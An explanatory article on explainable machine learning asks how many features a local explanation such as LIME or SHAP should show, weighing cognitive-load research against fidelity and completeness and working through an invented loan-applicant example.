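# How many features a local explanation should show

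## Local explanations, features and cognitive load

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model made one particular prediction, such as a high risk score for one loan applicant or a diagnosis of flu for one patient. It usually lists some of the model's inputs and shows how much each one contributed to the prediction. Listing too few can misrepresent why the model made the prediction, but listing too many may give readers more than they can take in.

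### Black-box models and explanations added afterwards

A simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A scorecard that adds points for missed payments and subtracts them for savings, for example, is short enough for anyone to follow. Researchers call a neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees a black box, because a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the many steps in between.

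A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-hoc methods from models built to be readable. It also distinguishes local explanations, which concern single predictions, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. The two best-known post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, work on any kind of model because they need only its inputs and outputs.

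Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. The explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Neither the accuracy figure nor an explanation that left out those words would have revealed the fault.

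A feature is one unit of input that an explanation can show, which may differ from the units the model uses. A text classifier may process each word as a long string of numbers, while the explanation shows the word itself. An image classifier works on pixels, while the explanation highlights patches of similar pixels. The designer can also group several raw inputs into one feature. For example, "missed payments" on a loan form might stand for two years of monthly records, which the designer can count as one feature or twenty-four.

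### A loan applicant with eight features

In this invented example, a lender's model uses eight features to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. Its average estimate across all applicants is 0.30, but its estimate for one applicant is 0.80. A post-hoc method has given each feature an attribution, which is a signed number for how far that feature moved the prediction.

| Feature | Attribution |
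|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.30 |
| Debt ratio | +0.22 |
| Missed payments | +0.18 |
| Short credit history | +0.10 |
| Income | −0.08 |
| Recent applications | +0.06 |
| Savings | −0.05 |
| Account age | +0.04 |
| Employment length | +0.03 |
| Sum of the eight attributions | +0.50 |
| Prediction for this applicant | 0.80 |

A plus sign means that the feature raised the estimated risk. Income and savings have minus signs because they lowered it. The features are listed by the size of their contribution, ignoring the sign, so an explanation that shows only the largest few would take them from the top of the list.

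Lundberg and Lee call methods that produce this kind of list additive feature attribution methods. The explanation is a sum, φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₈, in which φ₀ is the starting value and every other φ is the attribution of one feature. LIME and SHAP both produce explanations of this form, but they compute the values differently.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate is usually linear, and its coefficients serve as the attributions. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fitting. Each has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The designer fixes in advance how many features the surrogate may use.

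SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the applicant's feature values, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average one. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* describes the feature values as entering a room one at a time in random order. Each arrival changes the prediction, and a feature's share is the average change it makes over all possible orders. Eight features can enter in 40,320 orders, and the work grows so fast with the number of features that software usually estimates the shares from a sample. The shares add up exactly to the gap. In the chapter's example, a model prices a flat at €300,000 against an average of €310,000. A nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the second-floor location adds nothing and a ban on cats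 takes off €50,000.

The loan table is a SHAP-style explanation, since its numbers add up to the full +0.50. An attribution of +0.22 for debt ratio does not mean that the estimate would fall to 0.58 if the applicant cleared the debt, because a Shapley value is an average over many combinations of features, not a forecast of the effect of a change. The numbers also depend on the comparison group. *Shapley Values* explains why a model judged a certain penguin unlikely to be female, first by comparing it with all the penguins in the data and then with only its own species. Body weight became the main reason in the second comparison. Similarly, if a lender compared the applicant only with other first-time borrowers, short credit history might rank lower. The top three features can therefore change even when the model and the applicant stay the same.

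### K, fidelity and adequacy

K is the number of features an explanation shows. For the loan applicant it can be anything from one to eight.

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the behaviour of the model it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means the surrogate should match the black box near the case being explained. They concede that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the black box is strongly curved even close to the case. Knab and colleagues add that fidelity can also suffer when the altered copies of the case represent its neighbourhood badly. A researcher can check fidelity without involving users by comparing the surrogate's outputs with the black box's.

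An explanation is adequate if the features it shows are enough to account for the prediction without misleading the user. It can be inadequate even when the attributions have perfect fidelity. The eight attributions in the table reproduce 0.80 exactly, but a letter that mentioned only the two smallest would give the applicant a false idea of what went wrong. One strict standard for adequacy is to require a sufficient set, which is a set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction, or make it very likely, whatever values the other features take.

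User studies seldom test whether an explanation is adequate. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people judged or used explanations of medical models. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation (58 studies), and SHAP was the most common method (17). Three studies looked at completeness (whether the explanation includes all the causes the model used), six at sufficiency (whether the reasons given are enough to make a decision), 13 at size (the amount of information shown) and 20 at cognitive load.

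### Cognitive load and how researchers measure it

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task requires of working memory, which holds the few items a person is thinking about at the moment. Psychologists call these items chunks, and one chunk may contain several features if the reader has learned to see them as a unit. The load depends partly on the material and partly on its presentation, so a cluttered chart of four features may be harder to understand than a clear chart of six.

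The easiest way to measure an explanation's cognitive load is to count the attributes in it, which researchers often do, according to *Incremental XAI* (2024). This count doesn't help in deciding how many features to show, because it assumes that every extra feature adds load and that each adds the same amount. The alternative is to measure load by observing people.

In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) timed how long participants studied a set of charts about house prices, after warning them that the charts would disappear before the next questions. They then tested recall by having participants redraw the charts from memory, and recognition by having them match feature names to unlabelled charts. Participants also rated their own effort on a seven-point scale. The charts described a whole model, so the study concerns global explanations, but the same measures would work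 for local ones. The study also gives a reason not to judge load by counting features alone, because a straight-line relationship imposed 1.83 units of load as a line graph and 0.69 as a single bar, judged by reading time.

Errors are another measure. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people written rules about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, which nobody could know about beforehand. They recorded how long each answer took, whether it was right, and how hard participants rated the explanation to use, from 1 to 5. In one task, simulation, participants predicted the system's output from the explanation and the inputs. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, which gave them close control over length but made their material somewhat different from a list of attributions.

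The standard instrument for self-rated effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at the NASA Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After finishing a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can weight the scales or average them. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) cites a count of 522 papers that used the index between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In 2024, nearly a tenth of CHI papers used it. Studies of explanations have been slower to adopt it. Of the twenty healthcare studies of load that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found, five used NASA-TLX and nine used their own questionnaires, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

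These measures need not agree. Someone can skim a long explanation, report that it was easy and then get the answer wrong. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, therefore combined mental effort, task performance and task time into a single score of mental efficiency. Herm tested 271 prospective physicians on COVID-19 X-ray images and found that local explanations scored best. Herm compared kinds of explanation, so the result does not show how long a local one should be. Herm also searched the earlier literature on explanations and cognitive load and found 17 relevant publications, only five of which included empirical tests.

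An explanation can reduce cognitive load. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports NASA-TLX ratings from people working with Bayesian optimisation, a technique for finding good settings in few trials. Mental demand and effort were lower with an explanation than without one. People who get no explanation still have to work out what the system is doing, which takes effort. The first few features on a list may well reduce the reader's effort, with only later ones increasing it.

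### Which of the eight, and for whom

At least three people might want to see the loan table, for different reasons. According to *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019), the applicant may want to know why the lender said no and what would help next time. Debt ratio is useful for both. A short credit history explains part of the refusal, but the applicant can do little about it except wait.

In the demonstration that accompanies IBM's explanation toolkit, described in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), the loan officer makes the final decision and wants to know why the model recommends approval or denial and how similar customers fared. Features that weigh against the recommendation matter to the officer. If the model recommends denial and the explanation shows only debt ratio and missed payments, the officer may think the model overlooked the applicant's good income and count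 it a second time.

The auditor is more interested in the model than in the applicant. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), on the same toolkit, assigns data scientists to check the model before deployment, and an outside auditor would have similar questions. A small attribution can matter a great deal to an auditor. If employment length were a proxy for age, its attribution of +0.03 would be worth investigating, though it would be of little use to the applicant. Researchers have studied auditors far less than they have studied decision-makers. In the healthcare review, 50 of the 82 studies concerned decision support and one concerned model auditing.

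An explanation can fail any of these readers by leaving out what mattered. An applicant who hears only about debt may pay it down, apply again and be refused again because of the missed payments. *Incremental XAI* also warns that oversimplified explanations erode trust.

A local explanation can also show more than the reader can use. Ribeiro and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. *Mediators* (2022) notes that people explaining things to each other pick out a few causes to spare the listener effort, and asks that machine explanations be concise as well as sufficient. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites a user study in which people were less likely to understand SHAP charts than simpler explanations, and found the charts more taxing. It argues that an incomplete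 explanation may be more useful if the user can understand it properly.

Eight features are far fewer than hundreds, and a loan officer might not struggle with all eight. It is also unclear who should decide how many to show. Abdul and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers typically leave the choice to application developers, who find it hard to make in the abstract. User studies could help developers choose, but research on tabular data, like the loan file, still has gaps. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which deals with explanations that show typical example cases instead of features, calls for research on how explanation size affects people's performance and response time.

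## The argument from memory limits and from simplicity

There are two theoretical reasons to show only a few features. People can hold only a few items in working memory, and they tend to prefer explanations that cite few causes. Both ideas come from psychology and are older than LIME and SHAP, so applying them to a list of attributions takes some care.

### Seven items, then four chunks

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments on two very different tasks. In one, people heard a single tone and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Similarly, people could reliably tell apart about five levels of loudness and about four of saltiness.

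In the other task, people heard a list of items, one per second, and repeated it back. They managed about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, but the two spans were close. Miller concluded that memory for lists depends on the number of chunks and hardly at all on how much information each chunk contains, whereas judging a single tone does depend on the amount of information. He thought it a fundamental mistake to treat the two limits as one, and suspected that the recurring seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

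Neither task is much like reading a chart of attributions, but another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Listeners rated tones that varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness, duration and location, with five possible values for each. Out of 15,625 possible tones, they could identify about 150 without error. That is many more than with pitch alone, but little better than telling high from low on each quality. Miller wrote that as the number of variables grows, people take in more in total but judge each one less accurately. Someone reading a long list of features might likewise get a rough idea of many instead of a precise idea of a few. Miller guessed that people can judge about ten qualities at once, but added that there was no objective evidence for this.

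Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that the true limit on memory is lower, at three to five chunks for the average adult. People can exceed it with tricks, such as silently repeating five items from a list of eight while keeping the other three in mind. Cowan therefore relied on tasks that prevent such tricks. In some, people saw more items at once than they had time to rehearse. In others, they heard a list while attending to something else, or had to repeat an irrelevant word while memorising.

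Cowan defined a chunk as a collection of concepts with strong links to each other and much weaker links to anything else in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are four chunks for someone who recognises the four American organisations, and up to twelve for someone who doesn't. Cowan acknowledged that the memory limit appears only under carefully controlled conditions, and that many psychologists may think capacity varies too much between tasks for any general estimate.

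### Few causes

The second reason for brevity is that people are more satisfied with explanations that cite fewer causes. *Explaining by Removing* cites Tania Lombrozo (2007), among others, for this finding. However, satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding.

Causes in this sense also may not correspond to features. *Explaining by Removing* treats each feature as a possible cause of the model's output, which it distinguishes from causes in the outside world. Suppose losing a job led to the loan applicant's higher debt ratio, missed payments and recent applications for credit. A friend could explain the refusal by citing only the job loss, but an accurate account of the model would need all three features. A preference for few causes therefore doesn't directly determine K.

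In work published in 2019, Tim Miller studied how people choose which causes to mention. An event usually has a long chain of causes, and the speaker picks out the most relevant ones. According to the summary in *Mediators*, people favour causes that are abnormal or intentional. They also consider whether a cause was necessary for the outcome, whether it was sufficient and whether it would still hold if circumstances changed.

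This supports short explanations, but not necessarily ones that show the features with the largest attributions. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1982 that when people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to undo whatever was surprising. If the applicant had always carried a lot of debt but had never missed a payment before this year, a friend would probably mention the missed payments first, even though SHAP gives debt ratio the larger attribution. A list of the top three features is as short as a human explanation, but it might not include the features a person would choose.

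### A chart stays in view

The main objection to the argument from memory is that readers of a chart don't have to memorise it. Tufte (2003), in *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, complained that interface designers had used Miller's paper to justify limiting lists and slides to seven items, although the experiments tested memory for dull, unrelated material. Cowan's review gives such a rule even less support. It excludes experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then report some of them, look again and report more.

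Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, expresses the point as a formula. Cognitive overload is

O = max(0, m − v − W)

where m is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, v is the number of those items in view, and W is the capacity of working memory, about four chunks. Overload is whatever remains after subtracting what the person can see and what the person can remember, and it cannot fall below zero. Reddy devised the formula for people who analyse data through a chatbot, where earlier results scroll off the screen, but it is easy to apply to explanations. The cases below are invented.

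| Situation | m | v | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chart with ten bars, all on screen | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Eight reasons that a bank employee reads out by phone | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| A chart with eight bars, which a loan officer compares with another applicant's chart after closing it | 16 | 8 | 4 |

If a user needs ten bars and can see all ten, the calculation is 10 − 10 − 4 = −4, so overload is zero. The phone call causes more overload with fewer features. The formula also gives some reason to be cautious about tests in which people redraw a chart from memory, as Abdul and colleagues had them do, because participants must memorise something that most users could look at again.

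Reddy calls the formula a first-order approximation and leaves testing it to future experiments. The formula counts every item equally and treats each as either visible or not. Its biggest weakness for choosing K is that overload is zero whenever everything is in view, whether the chart has ten bars or five hundred. Nobody could make sense of five hundred bars at a glance, so the formula must omit some of the difficulty of reading a chart.

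### Comparing and combining what is visible

Part of what is missing is the effort of comparing. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, recruited 220 people online and showed each one a bar graph for 15 seconds. The graphs had only four or six bars, and each contained something improbable, such as a child who became shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. After the graph disappeared, participants described what they had noticed, then answered a direct question about whether they had seen the improbable pattern. Between 44% and 58% had missed it when the relevant bars were apart, compared with between 0% and 32% when the bars were next to each other.

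Participants answered from memory, so the experiment doesn't show how people perform while looking at a chart. But both groups had to remember their graphs, so memory alone can't explain why one group did so much better. Boger and Franconeri attribute the difference to a limit on comparisons, since people may be able to judge only one relationship at a time. Four bars form six pairs, eight form 28 and ten form 45. Sorting the bars by size spares the reader many of these comparisons, because the order shows which feature counted for more.

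The results also suggest that layout can matter more than the number of bars. One version of the graph about children's heights had six bars and another had four. When the relevant bars were apart, 46% of participants missed the pattern in the six-bar version and 44% missed it in the four-bar version. Putting those bars together cut the figures to 13% and 0%. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, but a designer with a confusing eight-bar chart might do better to rearrange the bars than to delete four of them.

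Combining features is harder than comparing them. Graeme Halford and colleagues, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others. For example, a loan model that penalises high debt only when income is low has a two-way interaction. The participants, who were 30 academics according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), used bar graphs to complete descriptions of the interactions. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

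Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people can't easily break them into smaller problems. But a LIME or SHAP explanation is a sum, so the loan officer can read the bar for debt ratio, then the bar for missed payments, without keeping all eight in mind. Halford's limit of about four variables matters when someone wants to know how features work together, for example whether lower debt would help an applicant whose credit history is still short. No one can work that out from an ordinary list of attributions, however long it is.

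Even reading one bar at a time can use up working memory if the reader is also doing something else. Cowan set aside tasks in which people must store and process items at the same time, such as comparing each item in a series with the one three places earlier. These tasks are difficult even though they involve few items. A loan officer who is checking an explanation against the lender's rules and the applicant's account may have room for fewer than four chunks. Longer explanations also take more time to read, as Lage and colleagues found.

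### Chunks and completeness

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks". They ask what form the chunks take, how many there are and how the explanation organises them. A chunk might be a raw feature, a broader concept such as "neurological disorder", or a whole example. An example contains much more information than a feature, so people may be able to handle fewer examples than features. Rules and hierarchies might help by limiting how much the reader has to process at once.

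Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these as hypotheses for experiments and don't propose a number. They count chunks in the explanation, whereas Cowan counts chunks in a person's mind, so two readers of the same eight bars may have different numbers of chunks in Cowan's sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect time and expertise to matter. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they already know.

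Covert, Lundberg and Lee, two of whom created SHAP, describe the choice in *Explaining by Removing* as a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. A fuller explanation conveys more about the model's behavior, but it may overload users or make them think they understand the model when they don't. Showing fewer features simplifies an explanation, but so does saying less about each one, for instance by naming the important features without giving their attributions. Covert and colleagues think this may suit non-technical users, who may find it hard to interpret signed numbers that add up to a prediction. By that reasoning, a list of five feature names could be easier to understand than a chart of three attributions.

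The loan table shows what a simpler explanation can leave out. Its three largest attributions are +0.22, +0.18 and +0.10, which happen to add up to the full +0.50, so a chart of those three would look complete. It would omit the other five, which cancel out but include income and savings, both of which counted in the applicant's favour. The trade-off is no guide to whether the simpler chart is worth that loss.

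*Overlooked and Underutilized* calls for experiments on explanation size to find a counterpart to Miller's number for tabular data, which researchers still lack. The proposed experiments concern example cases, so even a successful result might not apply to features. The paper also argues that someone who reads a row of 500 columns one by one soon exceeds Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two. Tufte objected to applying Miller's limit this way to information that stays in view, as the row does, although few people would want to read 500 columns anyway.

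### What theory can settle

Theory suggests a limit of about four unrelated features if a bank employee reads the reasons aloud or the user has to act after the chart has gone. Four is also a reasonable limit if the user has to work out how the features interact, though the evidence for that comes from Halford's experiment, not from tests of memory. Research on memory provides no maximum for a chart that stays on screen and that people can read one bar at a time.

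The argument from memory limits and simplicity can't set a minimum number of features for any kind of explanation, because that minimum depends on the model. If a prediction rests about equally on twenty features, an explanation that shows four of them will leave most of the prediction unexplained, however easy those four are to remember.

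## Whether surrogate models choose the number themselves

In LIME, the user has to supply K, the number of features, before the algorithm starts. It would make sense for the algorithm to choose K instead, since the minimum number of features depends on the model. The surrogate could then keep the features it needed and drop the others. Other methods derive the number from data, but each replaces K with some other choice, such as a penalty or a threshold.

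### LIME step by step

The textbook chapter *LIME* explains a model that detects spam in YouTube comments. One comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", has seven words if the smiley counts as one, and the model gives it a 99% probability of being spam. LIME makes copies of the comment with words deleted at random and weights each copy by the share of words that remain. The table shows five of the chapter's copies, with the model's output for each.

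| Words kept | Weight | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The probability is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is missing. LIME then selects K words and fits a linear model to the weighted copies using only those words. The chapter's explanation gives "channel!" a large positive weight and gives "visit" and the smiley weights of zero. For a harmless comment, "PSY is a good guy", the model's prediction is the same whichever word is missing, and the explanation has three words with zero weight. Both explanations have three words, although one would have been enough for the first comment and none for the second.

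The reason lies in what LIME minimises. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the surrogate g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the black box's output for an altered copy z, and π(z) is the copy's weight. The surrogate's output for the same copy is g(z′), where z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which features the copy keeps. L is therefore a weighted squared error, summed over the copies. Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (Otto, Kurtz and Birbil, 2025) gives LIME's version of Ω(g) as zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more.

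So the formula rules out a fourth feature when K is three and adds no penalty for it when K is four. The error on the copies can't rise when the surrogate gains a feature, because the surrogate could give that feature a weight of zero. The best surrogate within the limit will therefore normally use all K features, since the formula doesn't reward using fewer.

Ribeiro and colleagues list "Length of explanation K" among the algorithm's inputs. They used ten features in most of their experiments, and six words when they asked people to choose between two classifiers. They suggest K could be as large as the user can handle, or vary from case to case, but leave both ideas to future work.

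### How LIME fills the K places

A computer could try all 56 ways to choose three of the loan applicant's eight features. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features out of a hundred, which is too many to try, so the Python library lime offers three shortcuts, described in its documentation.

Forward selection starts with no features and tests each one alone. It keeps the one that gives the best fit, tests each of the others alongside it, and continues until it has K features. Choosing three of the loan features takes 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 fits. According to the documentation, this method requires a lot of computation when K is high.

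The highest-weights routine fits a single model to all the features, multiplies each weight by the feature's value and keeps the K features with the largest results, ignoring the sign. This is much faster, but because the model contains every feature, two features that vary together in the copies may split the weight between them and both rank below a less useful third feature.

The third routine, which Ribeiro and colleagues used, relies on the lasso. This is a form of regression that minimises

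squared error + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

When the lasso penalty λ is very high, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter the model, usually one at a time. LIME lowers λ until K features, the number the user requested, have non-zero weights, and then recalculates those weights without the penalty. If λ were fixed, the lasso would determine the number of features instead of the user.

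The library's default option, "auto", chooses the selection routine but leaves K to the user. It uses forward selection if the user requests six features or fewer, and highest weights otherwise. *DLIME* (2019) describes the cut-off as the number of attributes in the dataset, but the documentation bases it on the number requested. The option "none" ignores K and uses every feature.

The R packages work in much the same way. The manual for the R version of lime gives the same rule for "auto". According to the tidymodels documentation, lime's function has no default number of features, so users have to choose one. The documentation for *LocalModel* in the R package iml defines k as the number of features "as set by the user".

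According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME's final surrogate is by default a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. This makes the weights smaller but almost never exactly zero, so LIME needs a separate selection step to limit the number of features.

### SHAP and the charting software

SHAP has no complexity term at all. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values by regression, in the same form as LIME. The penalty is zero, and the copies have different weights. If there are D features, a copy that keeps s of them has the weight

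(D − 1) / [C(D, s) · s · (D − s)]

where C(D, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from D. With eight features, a copy that keeps one of them or seven of them has a weight of 7 / (8 × 1 × 7) = 0.125. A copy that keeps four has a weight of 7 / (70 × 4 × 4), or about 0.006. For copies that keep every feature or none, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the attributions to add up to the full gap between this prediction and the average.

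SHAP gives every feature an attribution, although some may be zero. If a SHAP chart shows only the top few, the charting software or its user chose how many to show after the calculation. LIME is similar for images. The lime library's default limit on the number of features in the surrogate is far above the number of patches in any ordinary picture, so the surrogate uses all of them, and a display function then highlights a few.

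The one exception is KernelSHAP, which, according to the SHAP documentation, can select features with a lasso before it estimates their values and has kept ten by default since version 0.47.0. The values still add up to the full gap, so the ten features absorb whatever the others contributed. The sum would be exact with any ten features, so a user who sees ten bars for a model with 92 features can't infer from it that the other 82 played no part.

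### Penalties and tree depth

Fitting a surrogate can determine how many features it uses if each extra feature adds a finite penalty. In the invented figures below, the second column is the lowest error that a surrogate of the loan model can reach with a given number of features. The remaining columns add either LIME's complexity term or a fixed penalty per feature to that error.

| Features | Error | LIME, K = 3 | Error + 5 per feature | Error + 7 per feature |
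|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 67 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 42 | 46 |
| 3 | 20 | **20** | 35 | **41** |
| 4 | 14 | ∞ | **34** | 42 |
| 5 | 11 | ∞ | 36 | 46 |
| 6 | 9 | ∞ | 39 | 51 |
| 7 | 8 | ∞ | 43 | 57 |
| 8 | 8 | ∞ | 48 | 64 |

A penalty of five gives four features and a penalty of seven gives three, though nobody sets the number of features directly. The number depends partly on the model, since a model that relied on a single feature would get a shorter explanation at either penalty. But it also depends on the penalty, which somebody has to choose, and it is harder to judge whether five is a sensible penalty than whether four is a sensible number of features.

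Decision trees have a similar setting. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest depth as the measure of a tree's complexity. A tree of depth three applies at most three yes-or-no conditions, such as "debt ratio above 40%", to any one applicant. The explanation is the list of those conditions, so it includes at most three features, and fewer if the tree tests the debt ratio twice. *bLIMEy* (2019), which treats the surrogate as a replaceable part of LIME, recommends a linear model for showing how much each feature matters and a tree for showing conditions like these. Trees can also select features for a linear surrogate. The introductory guide to the R version of lime describes one such routine, which limits the number of splits and may return fewer features than the user requested.

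Developers of LIME variants have mostly worked on problems other than choosing the number of features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 15 methods, including the original LIME and the paper's own. Ten have linear surrogates of some kind. The listed improvements are mainly better sampling, higher fidelity and greater stability, and none is a way of choosing that number.

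### Thresholds in place of K

Another approach is to set what the explanation must achieve and let that determine its length. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) describes a rule that adds features from the largest absolute attribution to the smallest until they cover a chosen fraction of the absolute total. The loan applicant's eight absolute attributions total 0.76. Two features cover half of that, but covering 80% takes five and covering 90% takes six. The rule adapts to the model, because an applicant with one dominant feature would get a shorter list at the same threshold. The rule doesn't set the threshold, however, so the length still depends on that choice.

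A threshold can also apply to the certainty of the prediction. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a model approves. To guarantee approval whatever the other features are, the explanation might need six conditions, including income, debt ratio and length of employment. An explanation with two conditions, an income of at least $65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%, might hold for 98% of the applicants who meet them. A designer can fix the number of conditions and look for the set with the fewest exceptions, or set a maximum share of exceptions and look for the smallest set.

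The second option is appealing because its threshold has a clear meaning, but the set is very hard to compute. Koriche and colleagues cite proofs that finding a set close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard for neural networks and even for decision trees, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Software may have to return a longer set than necessary.

Strict guarantees are still feasible for some models. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a logic-based tool, on three datasets of attacks on mobile networks. VoTE-XAI finds minimal explanations, which would lose the guarantee if any feature were removed.

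| Features in the data | Features with positive SHAP values | Features in one minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The minimal explanations are shorter, and nobody had to choose a K. Four to six features would suit most readers, but 27 to 41 probably would not. A designer who wanted short explanations for the second dataset would have to give up the guarantee or set a limit after all. The SHAP column leaves out features with negative values, so the full SHAP explanations may have been longer than it shows.

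### Numbers taken from the data

Statisticians have standard ways of deciding how many variables a regression should include, and some explanation software uses them. The R package localModel, a variant of LIME, fits a lasso and sets λ by cross-validation, as ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* describes. Cross-validation fits the surrogate to some of the altered copies with various values of λ, then keeps the value whose surrogate best predicts the black box's output on the rest. A feature that improves the fit only by chance usually won't improve those predictions.

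KernelSHAP offers two other rules, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which penalise each extra feature. Until version 0.47.0 it used AIC by default whenever it had tested less than a fifth of the possible combinations of features. In a standard form,

AIC = n · ln(E/n) + 2k

where n is the number of copies, E is the squared error and k is the number of features. The rule adds a feature if this lowers the total.

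These rules suit ordinary statistics, where data are scarce and the danger is mistaking noise for a pattern. But an explanation algorithm can generate any number of copies. Suppose that adding account age to the loan surrogate cuts the squared error by 0.2%. With 500 copies, the first term falls by 1.0 and the second rises by 2, so AIC leaves account age out. With 5,000 copies, the first term falls by 10.0, so AIC includes it. The extra copies make the explanation longer, even though the applicant and the model haven't changed. Cross-validation has the same weakness, since more copies let it detect smaller effects. These methods find how many effects can be distinguished from noise, which may be far more than a user needs to know about.

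In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) looked for peaks in text, which are words whose attribution is higher than those of the words on either side and higher than the average for the whole text. They tested this on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The texts averaged 21 words or word pieces, and people asked to highlight the most important ones marked about four.

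The peak rule gave an average of 4.5 words with one version of SHAP and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients, a method that uses the model's gradients. The first figure is close to the human average, although the rule makes no use of human judgements. The model and the sentences were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the attribution method. The rule can't be applied to a loan file, because the columns have no natural order and therefore no neighbours.

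Kamp and colleagues judged the rule mainly by whether different attribution methods picked the same words. For two of the methods, it generally improved agreement compared with fixed numbers below five, but there was no improvement over fixed numbers above five. Agreement is a problematic measure for judging K. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that a high K inflates it. If K were eight, any two explanations of the loan decision would contain the same features. The paper adds that earlier rules of this type did not explicitly account for negative attributions. A rule that selected only high values would never pick the applicant's income or savings.

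### Features that add nothing, and features that change between runs

The best argument for trusting the surrogate is a result in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which proves that LIME gives a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature the black box doesn't use. If a lender's file had 200 columns and the model used six, LIME would single out those six, given enough perturbed samples.

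Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. But the researchers had set K to ten, the most words the classifiers could use, so the test shows that LIME finds the right features when K is large enough, not that it would have found the right K.

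Even a perfect surrogate may keep features that users would consider irrelevant. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain and subtracts background noise recorded in another. LIME and KernelSHAP give weight to both regions. This is correct, since the model uses both, but a doctor might think that the second region was involved in the disease.

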